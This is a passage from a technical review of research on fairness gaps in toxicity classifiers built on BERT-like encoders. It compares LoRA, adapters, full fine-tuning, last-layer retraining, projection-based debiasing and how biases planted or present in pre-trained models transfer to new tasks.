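At rank 0, LoRA adds no correction, so the encoder stays frozen. At rank 768, it can make any change to the matrices it applies to. Rank is therefore a natural scale for the test, but an imperfect one, because changing a few weights can move the embeddings a long way. The trigger tokens added to frozen BERT moved them without changing any of the encoder's weights. Similar accuracy also doesn't guarantee similar models. *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (Alderete, Betageri and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work in which LoRA came close to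 the accuracy of full fine-tuning on six classification tasks, but the directions it added to the weight matrices were almost unrelated to the pre-trained ones.

### Adapters and LoRA on toxicity data

Bui and von der Wense (2024), in *The Trade-off between Performance, Efficiency, and Fairness in Adapter Modules*, compared both methods with full fine-tuning on BERT, GPT-2 and two sizes of RoBERTa. They used Civil Comments, HateXplain, and about 400,000 online biographies from which the models had to identify a person's occupation. They trained each version with five random seeds, which matters because Baldini and colleagues found that gaps varied considerably between seeds. For the toxicity data, they adopted Baldini and colleagues' broad groups and definition of the equalized-odds gap (the larger of the two differences).

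These are some of the results for Civil Comments. The gaps are in percentage points, with standard deviations across seeds:

| Model and method | Balanced accuracy | Religion gap | Race gap | Gender gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, full fine-tuning | 84.1% | 19.4 ± 1.3 | 9.3 ± 0.6 | 8.1 ± 0.5 |
| BERT, adapters | 83.9% | 21.0 ± 2.7 | 9.4 ± 0.3 | 7.6 ± 1.7 |
| BERT, LoRA | 83.9% | 21.7 ± 2.1 | 9.5 ± 1.0 | 9.0 ± 0.8 |
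| RoBERTa-base, full fine-tuning | 85.7% | 18.8 ± 0.9 | 11.1 ± 0.8 | 6.4 ± 0.7 |
| RoBERTa-base, adapters | 84.6% | 20.6 ± 0.6 | 9.2 ± 0.9 | 8.3 ± 1.4 |
| RoBERTa-base, LoRA | 85.0% | 18.8 ± 1.0 | 12.4 ± 1.6 | 8.1 ± 0.9 |
| GPT-2, full fine-tuning | 83.6% | 19.1 ± 1.8 | 8.4 ± 0.8 | 8.2 ± 0.5 |
| GPT-2, LoRA | 83.2% | 20.2 ± 0.5 | 11.1 ± 0.1 | 6.3 ± 0.1 |

Bui and von der Wense write that adapters and LoRA tend to "slightly decrease EO" here. Their appendix shows that they mean fairness decreased, not that the gap shrank. Across all four models, the gap was larger with adapters or LoRA than with full fine-tuning in 15 of 24 comparisons.

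None of BERT's six changes is clearly larger than chance variation between seeds. The effects are clearer in the other models, where some gaps narrowed and others widened. With GPT-2, LoRA widened the race gap by 2.7 points and narrowed the gender gap by 1.9, and both changes are many times their standard errors. With RoBERTa-base, adapters narrowed the race gap and widened the religion gap. Overall accuracy stayed nearly the same.

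The results on HateXplain are more consistent. Updating only a small part of the encoder produced a larger religion gap than full fine-tuning in seven of eight comparisons, and a smaller race gap in seven of eight. In RoBERTa-large, LoRA raised the religion gap from 16.7 to 21.5 points and lowered the race gap from 14.9 to 12.4. But all eight comparisons use the same 496 test posts about religion, so a few unusual posts could affect them all.

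Across the two toxicity datasets, the religion gap was larger with adapters or LoRA than with full fine-tuning in 13 of 16 comparisons. This is the paper's best evidence that updating more of the encoder helps, and religion was also the category with the largest gaps. The results for race and gender don't support the same conclusion.

On the biographies, accuracy stayed within half a point of full fine-tuning. The fairness measure was the difference between how often a model correctly identified men's and women's occupations. In occupations where over 70% of the people are women, this difference grew in six of eight comparisons, with the largest increase, from 20.8 to 24.0 points, for RoBERTa-base with LoRA.

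Bui and von der Wense also sorted the groups by how biased the fully fine-tuned model was. Switching to adapters or LoRA changed the gap little where that bias was low, but sometimes widened or narrowed it a lot where the bias was high. They warn that these methods could amplify existing bias. However, some of this pattern would appear even if the choice of method had no effect, because large gaps vary more between seeds, as the standard deviations for religion show, and a gap already close to zero can't shrink much.

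The paper's most direct test varied the number of added weights on Civil Comments, from 230,000 to 7 million for adapters and from 295,000 (rank 8) to 2.4 million (rank 64) for LoRA. Size had no clear relation to fairness across BERT, RoBERTa-base and GPT-2. In BERT, the race and gender gaps seem to have shrunk as the adapters got smaller, but the smallest adapters were also less accurate, so this may not be a real improvement.

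### Why two papers disagree about rank

Two other papers reach different conclusions about LoRA. Das, Romanelli and colleagues (2024) conclude in *Low-rank finetuning for LLMs* that low ranks worsen accuracy gaps between majority and minority groups. Ding, Liu and colleagues (2024) find in *On Fairness of Low-Rank Adaptation of Large Models* that LoRA and full fine-tuning don't differ consistently, and that rank has little effect.

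Much of the disagreement arises because the papers define "group" differently. In the classification experiments by Das and colleagues, models label film reviews and other sentences as positive or negative, and the two "groups" are the positive and negative texts. They created a minority by removing up to three quarters of the training texts in one class. Their accuracy gap is therefore between classes, not social groups. The nearest equivalent in toxicity classification is that models miss toxic comments because these are rare, which can happen equally for every identity.

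Even for gaps between classes, the effect of rank varies by model. For GPT-2 on SST2, a dataset of short texts, the gap in one setting was 17.4 points at rank 2, 19.5 at rank 8, 14.2 at rank 64 and 8.8 with full fine-tuning. For OPT, a larger model from Meta, the corresponding gaps were 6.9, 7.7, 7.7 and 7.4. Under LoRA, the gap widened faster for BERT than for GPT-2 as the minority class became rarer. These results mostly come from single training runs. The table also gives identical numbers for OPT on film reviews in two settings, which looks like a copying error.

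Insufficient training is a plausible explanation for the gaps at low rank. A model that hasn't learned to tell two classes apart can still do well on average by choosing the more common one, but its errors then fall mostly on the rare class. Das and colleagues found that the predicted probabilities for the two classes were closer together at low ranks, which fits this explanation. The problem can be severe. In the 2026 paper *Annotation Entropy Predicts Per-Example Learning Dynamics in LoRA Fine-Tuning*, BERT with LoRA had an accuracy of 33.3% at rank 1, no better than guessing on a task with three possible answers, and 55.4% at rank 16.

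The learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, also matters. Das and colleagues list a single rate of 0.00002 for classification. For LoRA on BERT, Bui and von der Wense found that 0.0005 worked best, 25 times higher, and with that setting accuracy hardly changed between ranks 8 and 64. Alderete and colleagues tested the effect of learning rate more carefully, on a modern encoder with 400 million weights that had to recognise unsafe prompts to chatbots. With conventional learning rates, full fine-tuning was 2 to 3 points more accurate than LoRA. When they chose both rates by the same search, the difference disappeared. They used 15 seeds for each version but didn't report results by identity group.

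Ding and colleagues avoided most of this problem by making sure that LoRA could match full fine-tuning in overall performance. They also studied groups closer to those in this report. They fine-tuned Llama-2 and Mistral, language models with 7 billion weights each, to detect hate speech in short texts that target particular genders, races, religions or sexual orientations. With five seeds per model, LoRA was about as accurate as full fine-tuning on most groups. Where the two methods' equalized-odds gaps differed, the method with the larger gap could be different for Llama-2 and Mistral.

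They also varied the rank from 0 to 4,096 on Llama-2, whose attention matrices are 4,096 numbers wide. Rank 0 presumably means only the classification head was trained. If so, the experiment ranges from a frozen model to unrestricted changes in the matrices LoRA modifies, and it is the closest thing to the test proposed at the start of this section. Neither accuracy nor the fairness gaps changed much with rank. However, the results appear only as plots, and each test split has only about 1,200 texts about religion, divided among several faiths, so moderate differences between ranks could have gone unnoticed.

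Ding and colleagues did find cases where LoRA was less fair. A small image model was less accurate at judging the age of Black people under LoRA than under full fine-tuning. The difference disappeared with a larger, better pre-trained model, so it wasn't an inevitable result of the low rank. *FairLoRA* (2024) likewise reports no consistent pattern on images, even at the lowest rank it tested.

Das and colleagues found stronger evidence for an effect of rank in their second set of experiments, on text generation. They collected harmful completions that Llama-2 and OPT had produced for prompts about gender and sexual orientation, had another model write five positive alternatives to each, and fine-tuned the models on these alternatives. Full fine-tuning removed most of the harmful completions. LoRA removed fewer, and at the lowest ranks the models behaved much as they had before fine-tuning.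 Their word predictions also stayed closer to the original model's at lower ranks.

This needn't conflict with the results on hate speech. In the text generation experiments, the bias was in the pre-trained model and the new data was written to correct it, so staying close to the original model preserved the bias. In toxicity classification, however, the labels are also skewed, as Dixon and colleagues found. A larger update can remove some pre-trained associations while strengthening others that come from the labels. Whether it helps a given group depends on which effect is larger, which could explain why the results for toxicity are mixed.

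### Opposite effects for gender and race

Gomezjurado Gonzalez, Naganuma and colleagues (2025), in *On Fairness of Task Arithmetic*, provide a newer comparison on Civil Comments. They fine-tuned DistilBERT fully and with LoRA at rank 8. Accuracy was between 94.4% and 94.8% for both. The table shows the largest gap they found between subgroups, with the ranges they report:

| Largest gap between subgroups | Full fine-tuning | LoRA |
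|---|---|---|
| Equalized odds, gender | 0.62 to 0.64 | 0.50 to 0.51 |
| Equalized odds, race | 0.26 to 0.35 | 0.46 to 0.49 |
| Demographic parity, gender | 0.09 to 0.11 | 0.07 to 0.08 |
| Demographic parity, race | 0.10 | 0.14 |

LoRA was fairer than full fine-tuning for gender but less fair for race, as it was with GPT-2 in Bui and von der Wense's experiments. On this evidence, switching from LoRA to full fine-tuning would reduce the race gap but increase the gender gap.

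The ranges are much too narrow, though. Gomezjurado Gonzalez and colleagues describe them as 95% confidence intervals from resampling the test comments. Measuring a gap of about 0.5 as precisely as their LoRA result for gender would take roughly 100,000 test comments with the same label about a single subgroup. Bui and von der Wense count only about 93,000 comments in all of Civil Comments that mention any gender or sexual orientation. The real uncertainty must be far greater, especially since the largest gap probably involves a small subgroup. The similar accuracies aren't very reassuring either, because so few of the comments are toxic.

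The same comparison was also run with Qwen2.5, a small language model, for gender only. The gap rose from 0.06–0.08 with full fine-tuning to 0.23–0.36 with LoRA. But accuracy fell from about 88% to about 78%, so the LoRA model again looks badly trained, and the result is weak evidence about the effect of low rank itself.

Another of their experiments comes closer to showing steady improvement. They fine-tuned a separate copy of Llama-2 on the hate speech texts about each gender subgroup, and subtracted the pre-trained weights θ₀ from each copy to get the change Δθᵢ. Then they added all the changes to the original model, scaled by a factor λ:

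θ(λ) = θ₀ + λ Σᵢ Δθᵢ

λ scales the sum of the subgroups' changes to the pre-trained model, so λ = 0 leaves the model unchanged and a higher λ moves it further away. Accuracy peaked around λ = 0.2, where the gaps were relatively large. Beyond 0.3 the gaps kept shrinking while accuracy stayed close to that of ordinary full fine-tuning. The gaps may have shrunk because the updates were larger or because the method rebalances the groups. The sum gives every subgroup's change the same weight, however few texts the subgroup has, whereas the largest subgroups dominate ordinary fine-tuning. Several subgroups also have only 59 to 178 texts each.

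Outside toxicity classification, *Pruning for Efficiency, Paying in Fairness* (2026) compared a speech recognition model before and after LoRA training. The share of words it got wrong fell from 21.6% to 17.7%, but the ratio of Black speakers' error rate to Asian speakers' rose from 1.99 to 2.20. Every group benefited, and those with the lowest error rates benefited most. Since errors fell overall, the absolute difference between Black and Asian speakers may have barely changed.

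Neither of the two comparisons on Civil Comments includes a frozen encoder with only a trained head, although that version takes the least compute to train. Adding it would show whether going from no encoder update to a small one has a large effect on the gaps, which comparing ranks and adapter sizes can't show.

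## Retraining only the last layer of a fine-tuned model

Suppose a fully fine-tuned BERT misses 40% of the toxic comments about Christians. The encoder may give these comments nearly the same embeddings as harmless ones, so no simple head could separate them. Or the embeddings may differ, but the head weights their 768 numbers badly. To test which explanation is right, researchers can freeze the fine-tuned encoder and train a new head on comments balanced across identity and label. If worst-group accuracy rises a lot, the encoder already held the needed information. If it doesn't rise, the information may be missing, or the balanced data may have been badly chosen.

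A simplified head shows what balancing changes. Let a measure abusive wording, and let m be 1 if the comment mentions an identity and 0 otherwise. The head's score is then

s = wₐa + wₘm + b

In the version of Civil Comments that most of these studies use, 16.4% of the training comments that mention one of eight identities are toxic, compared with 7.9% of the rest. The odds of toxicity are 2.3 times higher when a comment mentions an identity, so ordinary training makes wₘ positive because this improves accuracy. In balanced data, toxicity is equally common with or without a mention, so wₘ falls towards zero.

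But balancing also raises b, because half of the balanced comments are toxic, compared with 11.3% of the original ones. If abusive wording is equally informative in both sets of comments, the estimated odds of toxicity rise about 12-fold for comments without an identity mention and 5-fold for those with one. The new head therefore scores comments with an identity mention lower relative to other comments than the original head did, but it flags more of both.

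### Deep feature reweighting

The standard version of this test comes from Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, who call it deep feature reweighting. On Civil Comments it works like this:

1. Fine-tune BERT-base in the ordinary way, here for five passes through the training data.
2. Discard the head. Compute embeddings for a separate set of held-out comments, and rescale each of the 768 numbers to have a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one.
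3. Sort these comments into 16 groups, one for each combination of eight identities and two labels. Keep every comment in the smallest group and draw equally many at random from each of the others. A comment that belongs to several groups counts towards the smallest.
4. Train a logistic regression on the balanced sample, with a penalty that pushes the weights of unhelpful numbers to exactly zero. Choose the strength of the penalty by worst-group accuracy.
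5. Repeat with ten random samples and average the weights.

Retraining only the last layer raised worst-group accuracy from 55.6% to 70.1% but lowered average accuracy from 92.1% to 87.2%. Group DRO, which trains the entire model to do well on its worst group, reached a worst-group accuracy of 69.9%.

The result depended on retraining the last layer on held-out comments. When Kirichenko and colleagues drew the balanced sample from the training set instead, worst-group accuracy was only 58.0%. After five passes, BERT probably fits the training comments so well that their embeddings show little sign of its errors on minority groups, which leaves a new last layer little to correct.

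Another of their experiments supports this explanation. When they fine-tuned BERT without the groups they counted as minorities, worst-group accuracy was 8.4%. Training a new head on training comments that included those minorities raised it to 66.5%. The encoder had not been fine-tuned on the minority comments, so they could serve the same purpose as held-out data. The encoder also represented toxicity fairly well in the groups left out of fine-tuning.

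### UNMASK and groups defined by text patterns

Deep feature reweighting needs comments with identity annotations, which most toxicity datasets lack. In *UNMASK*, Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) replaced the annotations with text patterns that a language model proposed.

The researchers gave 5,000 training comments, without their labels, to OpenAI's GPT-4o and asked for surface patterns, each written as a line of code that returns true or false for any comment. This produced 1,695 candidates. After removing duplicates and faulty code, they kept the patterns that were associated with a label in one part of the data and again in another, and selected ten of them.

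Six of the ten patterns contain words for identities, such as religions, races and sexual orientations. Together they cover all eight annotated identities except men and women. One pattern covers social issues such as racism and sexism. The other three are frequent use of "you", interjections, and insults such as "idiot".

To check that the classifier relied on these patterns, Ravuru and Srivastava had GPT-4o rewrite comments without them while keeping the meaning, and had a second language model check the rewrites. Removing religious keywords lowered BERT's toxicity probability by 43 percentage points, and removing insults lowered it by 67. These effects are hard to interpret because the rewrites removed several patterns at once, so a comment could lose an insult along with a religious word. An insult is also real evidence of toxicity, so a good classifier should lower its score when the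 insult is removed. All ten patterns passed this test, but interjections failed for BERT in a stricter version that removed one pattern at a time, leaving nine verified patterns.

Each pattern divides the training comments into four groups, according to whether the pattern is present and whether the comment is toxic. Ravuru and Srivastava drew equally many comments from each group, pooled them over all patterns, and trained a new head. They evaluated it on the same 16 annotated groups as Kirichenko and colleagues. The figures below are averages over three seeds, with standard deviations:

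| Worst-group accuracy | BERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 58.97% ± 1.32 | 55.66% ± 0.67 |
| New head, ten patterns | 70.67% ± 2.79 | 72.12% ± 0.26 |
| New head, nine verified patterns | 71.84% ± 1.94 | 71.91% ± 0.62 |
| Whole model fine-tuned on the balanced data, ten patterns | 65.57% ± 0.47 | 71.78% ± 1.71 |

Retraining only the last layer improved worst-group accuracy by 12 points for BERT and 16 for RoBERTa. Retraining the encoder as well gave a smaller improvement for BERT and about the same improvement for RoBERTa. Using only the verified patterns seems to help BERT slightly, but the 1.2-point difference is smaller than its standard error of about 2 points.

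Average accuracy for BERT fell from 92.59% to 90.99%, a much smaller loss than in the 2022 experiment. Ravuru and Srivastava don't report average accuracy for RoBERTa.

It is surprising that this worked with training comments, because Kirichenko and colleagues got only 58.0% with theirs. The two studies used different groups and types of penalty, which may explain the better result. The newer BERT may also have fitted its training data less closely, since Ravuru and Srivastava put its error rate at about 3%, presumably on the training comments. Neither paper tests these explanations.

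### How much of the gain is a lower threshold

After ordinary fine-tuning, BERT did worst, among 16 groups, on toxic comments about Christians, missing 41% of them. This is surprising because Bikkanur and Zorian found that BERT separates toxic from harmless comments about Christians better than it does for most other groups. A threshold that is too high for these comments would explain both results. A last layer retrained on data that is half toxic flags more comments of every kind, so it would miss fewer of these even if it gave identity words exactly the same weight as before.

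Several results suggest that this accounts for a good part of the improvement. Ravuru and Srivastava also formed groups from the ten single words most strongly associated with a label. All ten were insults and none referred to an identity, yet balancing on them raised BERT's worst-group accuracy to 64.8%, achieving about half of the full gain. This result had a standard deviation of 6.9 points between seeds. Selecting single words with the same statistical filter as the UNMASK patterns gave 68.2%, with much less variation.

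*On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* provides a similar comparison with four coarser groups, defined only by whether a comment mentions any of the eight identities and whether it is toxic. Training a new head on an ordinarily fine-tuned BERT raised worst-group accuracy from 61.0% to 78.8%. Fine-tuning BERT with equal weight on toxic and harmless comments, but no balancing by identity, reached 78.9% without a new head. However, the researchers used identity labels to decide when to stop training this second model.

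Lowering the threshold produces more false positives. In the 2022 experiment, average accuracy fell by 4.9 points. If the new head was at least as accurate as the old one on toxic comments overall, its false positive rate must have risen by at least 5.5 points. The corresponding minimum for UNMASK is 1.8 points. The added false positives could be mostly comments about gay or Black people without changing worst-group accuracy, as long as accuracy for another group was still lower.

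Ravuru and Srivastava report such a trade-off for a different correction, which trains BERT alongside a simple model that sees only the text patterns. Worst-group accuracy rose by 7 points, but the plain average over the 16 groups went from 77.7% to 77.6%. The correction made accuracy more even without making the classifier better at telling toxic from harmless comments about these identities. Ravuru and Srivastava don't break down the results by group for the new heads.

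The improvements still rule out missing information as the main cause of the original worst-group errors, since the threshold and weights are both part of the head. They are weaker evidence that the old head gave too much weight to identity mentions. A useful control would be to train another new head on held-out comments balanced by label but not by identity. Any further improvement from also balancing identities would then measure the misuse of group information.

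### Removing group information by projection

If a head relies too much on group information, developers can also remove that information from the embeddings. Chi and colleagues tested one such method, iterative null-space projection, on 42,906 comments from Civil Comments. They compared comments that mention Black people with those that mention other races or ethnicities.

The method trains a linear classifier to predict the group from the embedding z. The classifier's weights form a vector u, and only the part of z that points along u affects its prediction. The method subtracts that part:

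z′ = z − (u·z / ‖u‖²) u

The classifier can no longer tell the groups apart, but a new one may still find differences in other directions. The method therefore trains another classifier on z′, removes its direction too, and repeats. Within each round, Chi and colleagues used only comments with the same toxicity label, because equalized odds compares the groups separately for each label. They ran between 20 and 150 rounds, then trained a new classification head on what was left. Since each round removes one direction, 150 rounds remove up to a fifth of the 768 dimensions.

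The projection's effect depended heavily on the encoder. With BERT as Google released it, classification performance fell sharply as the number of rounds increased. With the fine-tuned version that had the lowest validation loss, the projection gave one of the best trade-offs between F1 and the equalized-odds gap of any method tested. With the version from the end of the same fine-tuning run, it had almost no effect on the gap.

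The failure on original BERT fits the geometry Chuang and Mroueh described, in which a gap appears when the direction from harmless to toxic overlaps with the direction between groups. Frozen embeddings separate toxic from harmless comments only weakly. If the few useful directions also carry group information, removing them lowers accuracy quickly. Fine-tuning makes toxicity easier to predict from the embedding, so a head can lose some directions without losing much accuracy.

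The lack of effect at the end of training is harder to explain. By then the encoder may represent some harmless comments about Black people much like toxic ones, and removing a direction that distinguishes the groups wouldn't separate them again. In that case, fine-tuning would have removed information from the encoder's representation that the last layer had previously only weighted badly.

A less worrying explanation is overfitting, which also seems to have spoiled head retraining on training comments. If Chi and colleagues learned the projections and the final head from the training comments, as is usual, there may have been almost no errors left to correct on those comments. The coarse-group experiments support this explanation. BERT trained to the end with equal weight on the two labels had a worst-group accuracy of only 63.4%, but retraining the head on held-out comments raised it to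 78.5%, so the embeddings still contained the information the head needed. Learning the projections from held-out comments would show whether the same applies to the racial gap.

Chi and colleagues also plotted embeddings from a BERT model they had fine-tuned to predict occupations from biographies. Within an occupation, the embeddings of men's and women's biographies tended to form small separate clusters. Ordinary fine-tuning had grouped the embeddings by occupation without erasing gender, even though the labels did not record gender.

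Linear erasure did improve the fully fine-tuned encoders in UNMASK. Ravuru and Srivastava removed the directions for their ten patterns in a single step, using a newer method called LEACE. Worst-group accuracy rose to 65.5% for BERT and 64.6% for RoBERTa, gains a little over half as large as those from a new head. Some of the bias therefore lies in directions that can be removed separately, although the patterns include insults as well as identities.

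### New heads on encoders without fine-tuning

Retraining the last layer shows what information a fine-tuned encoder contains, but not whether that information came from pre-training or fine-tuning. Distinguishing the two requires training a last layer on the same balanced data with an encoder that hasn't been fine-tuned for the task. *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* includes this control for images and for one text task, but not for Civil Comments.

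The text task, MultiNLI, is to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. Negation words such as "never" occur mostly in contradictions, so they play a role similar to identity words in toxicity data. The table shows how well a balanced head could predict the correct answer, and how well another could detect negation. All figures are accuracies on the worst of the six combinations of answer and negation:

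| What the head predicts | BERT-base | BERT-large | DeBERTa-base | DeBERTa-large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer, before fine-tuning | 37.4% | 34.4% | 58.5% | 61.8% |
| Answer, after fine-tuning | 73.8% | 76.6% | 82.3% | 84.8% |
| Negation, before fine-tuning | 69.9% | 57.6% | 77.0% | 66.4% |
| Negation, after fine-tuning | 83.6% | 81.0% | 80.0% | 68.3% |

Guessing would give 33%, so the original BERT embeddings were almost useless for this task. This may be partly because the head received BERT's pooled marker vector, which is a poor summary before fine-tuning. Pre-training still mattered, because a BERT trained on the task from random weights reached only 45.4%.

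Fine-tuning also made negation easier to detect in all four encoders. An encoder can thus get better at the task while representing the misleading cue more clearly, and a balanced head keeps the cue from dominating. Fine-tuning doesn't always make the cue clearer, though. Many models trained to recognise blond hair in photographs of celebrities, where most blond people were women, represented gender less clearly after training.

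For toxicity, the closest control is an experiment by Sattigeri and colleagues. They reduced the Muslim gap on frozen BERT by removing selected training comments' influence on the head. Their classifier's balanced accuracy was below 60%, so the experiment can't show how much usable information fine-tuning adds.

Fine-tuning doesn't guarantee good task features either. *Freeze then Train* (Ye, Zou and Zhang, 2022) shows that ordinary training learns the relevant features well only if they are less noisy than the misleading ones. Its alternative, which freezes certain features before training the rest, improved accuracy by 4.5% when the relevant features were very noisy. In Civil Comments, an identity mention is a noisy clue to toxicity, since about five in six comments with one are harmless. By this criterion, BERT should learn to recognise abuse reasonably well, which is consistent with the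 success of retraining the last layer. The condition could still fail for identities or topics where nearly every comment in the training data is toxic.

### The errors that a new head leaves

Even after the correction, BERT gets about 29% of the comments in its worst group wrong, compared with 9% overall. Hameed, Nanfack and Belilovsky (2024) suggest a possible reason in *Not Only the Last-Layer Features for Spurious Correlations*: networks sometimes discard useful information before the last layer, so a new head trained on that layer can't use it. They trained a head on selected features from all layers and improved worst-group accuracy on several standard benchmarks.

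A failed correction doesn't prove that the model's features lack the necessary information, though. On MultiNLI, the UNMASK head lowered BERT's worst-group accuracy from 62.1% to 37.9%. Ravuru and Srivastava think a new head can't correct shortcuts that are spread over three classes. But Kirichenko and colleagues raised worst-group accuracy on the same task from 65.9% to 74.7% with a new head, using annotated groups and held-out data. The features probably contained the information, but the UNMASK head didn't learn to use it from its pattern-based training sample.

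On Civil Comments, very different corrections give similar worst-group accuracy. In Kirichenko and colleagues' comparison on the 16 groups, four methods that account for minority groups when training the encoder reached 68.9% to 69.9%, and a new head on an ordinary encoder reached 70.1%. With the four coarse groups, seven ways of training the encoder gave worst-group accuracies from 61.0% to 80.4%. After each encoder was given a new balanced head, the range narrowed to 76.9% to 80.2%.

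The specialised methods did not keep a clear advantage, which suggests that ordinary fine-tuning does not destroy much of the information about minority groups. The remaining errors more likely come from something these classifiers share, such as the pre-trained model, the comments or the labels. Labels are a plausible source because even a better encoder or head cannot reliably predict the label of a comment whose few raters were evenly split.

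## Bias planted in a pre-trained model, then frozen or fine-tuned

Nobody knows exactly how much bias about Muslims or gay people BERT picked up from its pre-training text, so it is hard to tell how much of it reaches a toxicity classifier. One solution is to plant a known bias in a model, train the model on a new task, and compare a version with a frozen encoder to one in which all weights change. No toxicity study seems to have done this. The best evidence comes from image classification, where Salman, Jain and colleagues (2022) made the comparison in *When does Bias Transfer in Transfer Learning?*

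### A yellow square on pictures of dogs

Salman and colleagues started with ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs, and added a small yellow square to some of the dog pictures without changing the labels. A model trained on these pictures could learn to associate the square with dogs. They then replaced the model's last layer and trained the model on other collections, such as flowers, cars or food, that had no squares. They either trained only the new last layer, which corresponds to training a head on frozen embeddings, or updated the whole network.

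To measure the surviving bias, they took test pictures x that the finished classifier C labeled correctly, added the square, and counted how often the answer became wrong:

Pr[ C(x with square) ≠ y | C(x) = y ]

A square can also cause errors just by covering part of a picture, so Salman and colleagues ran the same test on a model whose pre-training pictures had no squares. The planted bias survived in both the frozen and fully fine-tuned versions, but it was weaker after full fine-tuning. They show these error rates only as bar charts, which don't give the exact difference.

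They use a linear classifier to explain why a bias can survive even when every weight is free to change. Training on an example x with label y changes the weights w by a multiple of

(σ(w·x) − y) x

where σ turns the score into a probability. Every change is therefore a multiple of some training example. If a direction v is perpendicular to all the examples, w·v keeps its pre-trained value however long training lasts. Something similar happens in BERT. If a word never occurs in the fine-tuning comments, its input vector gets no correction from them, although the layers above it still change.

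Planting the square in more pictures made the original model more sensitive to it, but had no clear effect on how much bias reached the new task. The bias did transfer, but only correlating its strength before and after would not have revealed that. This matters for language models because studies of fine-tuned models like BERT mostly find weak correlations between upstream and downstream bias.

Salman and colleagues also tried to remove the bias by adding squares at random to the new training pictures, so that the square no longer predicted any class. This worked with full fine-tuning, but some of the bias remained when the encoder was frozen.

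### Biases that survived full fine-tuning

The square is artificial, so Salman and colleagues repeated the comparison with more realistic biases:

| Bias in the pre-trained model | New training data | Frozen encoder | Full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yellow square suggests a dog | No squares | Bias remains | Weaker, but remains |
| Yellow square suggests a dog | Squares spread evenly over classes | Some remains | Removed |
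| People suggest a dog, not a cat | 485 cats and 485 dogs, no people | Remains | Remains |
| Men look old, women look young | 10,000 women, half of them old | Remains | Remains |
| Men look old, women look young | 10,000 faces, balanced by gender and age | Remains | Remains |
| Mesh pattern suggests a chain-link fence | Ten kinds of animals and vehicles | Remains | Remains |

The fence bias was already in ordinary ImageNet models rather than planted by the researchers. Networks trained from scratch on the new pictures didn't have it.

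The result with balanced faces is the most relevant to toxicity. The pre-training set had 4,000 old men but 1,000 old women, and 4,000 young women but 1,000 young men. The fine-tuning data was equally large and had 2,500 of each, yet the classifier still relied on gender to predict age more than a classifier that started from a balanced model did. Gender affects many of the features that also indicate age, whereas a yellow square in the corner is easy to separate from everything else. Identity words are probably more like gender than like the square.

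All these experiments used ResNet-18, a fairly small image network. A further test used the square with several other architectures. The bias still transferred when the encoder was frozen, but full fine-tuning seemed to remove more of it than it did in ResNet-18.

### How much new data it takes to correct a bias

Wang and Russakovsky (2023) are more optimistic in *Overwriting Pretrained Bias with Finetuning Data*. They updated all layers in every experiment and studied two kinds of bias: spurious correlation, where a model uses gender as a clue to something else, and underrepresentation, where the pre-training data lacks one variety of an object, such as bar soap rather than pump soap.

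For the first kind, they trained one model to tell men from women in photographs of celebrities, and three comparison models to recognise hats, bangs and chubby faces. They fine-tuned each on 1,024 photographs to recognise 11 other attributes. For seven attributes, the gender model ended up no more biased than the comparison models. For the other four, its false positive rates for women and men were further apart than theirs. This effect disappeared with enough fine-tuning photographs, about 512 for earrings and 4,096 for bags under the eyes. The inherited bias mattered more when the attribute was harder to learn than gender, and when the fine-tuning data linked the attribute more closely to gender.

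They then tried to reduce the bias by changing the mix of the new data. When women made up 20% of the people with eye bags, MoCo, a widely used pre-trained model, had a false positive gap of 46 points. Raising women's share to 30% cut the gap to 27 points and left the AUC at 0.88. At 40%, the gap was 5 points and the AUC was 0.85. Giving more weight to existing photographs of women with eye bags worked less well, with gaps of 34 and 17 points. With only 128 photographs, the mix had to change more to have the same effect.

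Underrepresentation also took little data to correct. Wang and Russakovsky fine-tuned an ImageNet model on 128 pictures of household objects, 10% of them from Dollar Street, a collection of photographs from homes around the world. It recognised 8.4% of the objects in Dollar Street test pictures, compared with 13.1% for a model pre-trained on geographically diverse pictures. Doubling the Dollar Street share, by about 13 pictures, raised the ImageNet model's accuracy to 21.7%. In a similar test on faces, pre-training lacked some variety, and raising the share of photographs that supplied it from 10% to 30% made up for the gap in 6 of 12 cases with 128 photographs and in 8 of 12 with 1,024.

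More data didn't always help. In one experiment, Wang and Russakovsky selected photographs in which the objects strongly predicted people's gender. Increasing the number of photographs from 1,000 to 10,000 widened the difference between the gender model and its comparison model. They suspect the new data was so skewed that the model still benefited from using the old association.

### Whether freezing explains the disagreement

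Wang and Russakovsky think Salman and colleagues reached a different conclusion because they froze layers. That can't be the whole explanation, since most of the biases in the table also persisted after full fine-tuning.

The two papers also measure different things. Salman and colleagues test whether starting from a biased model makes the finished classifier more biased than starting from an unbiased one. In their experiments on eye bags, Wang and Russakovsky measure the total gap, whatever its cause. The new photographs were also skewed, so they contributed part of the 46 points. Changing the mix of new photographs can also bring a gap close to zero by offsetting an inherited association without erasing it.

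Still, there is a good argument that freezing makes inherited bias harder to remove. If a cue, such as a yellow square or the word "gay", moves the embedding in a direction that the head also needs for the task, the head cannot ignore the cue without losing accuracy, as in Chuang and Mroueh's analysis of linear heads. Freezing preserves that overlap, while full fine-tuning can shrink the cue's effect on the embedding.

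*Rethinking Post-hoc Debiasing of Large Pretrained Models* (2026) found signs of this problem in frozen embeddings from models such as CLIP. When two pictures from different classes had very similar embeddings, they nearly always shared the misleading feature, such as the background. A simple head will struggle to separate such pictures.

A classifier's decisions can still change when BERT is frozen. Sattigeri and colleagues removed about 60% of the equalized-odds gap for comments about Muslims by changing only the head on a frozen BERT. Updating more weights doesn't reliably reduce bias. In experiments that included chest X-rays, *SWiFT* (2025) found that full fine-tuning on rebalanced data reduced bias inconsistently. Retraining only the last layer generally gave less bias and a higher AUC, though in some cases its AUC was poor.

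### Prompted models, whose weights never change

Prompting involves even less training than freezing, because developers change only the instructions and don't train a head. In *Evaluating Gender Bias Transfer between Pre-trained and Prompt-Adapted Language Models*, Mackraz, Sivakumar and colleagues (2024) tested Mistral, Falcon and two sizes of Llama 3 on 3,160 sentences, each containing two occupations and a pronoun. The task was to identify which occupation the pronoun referred to. In half of the sentences, either answer was possible.

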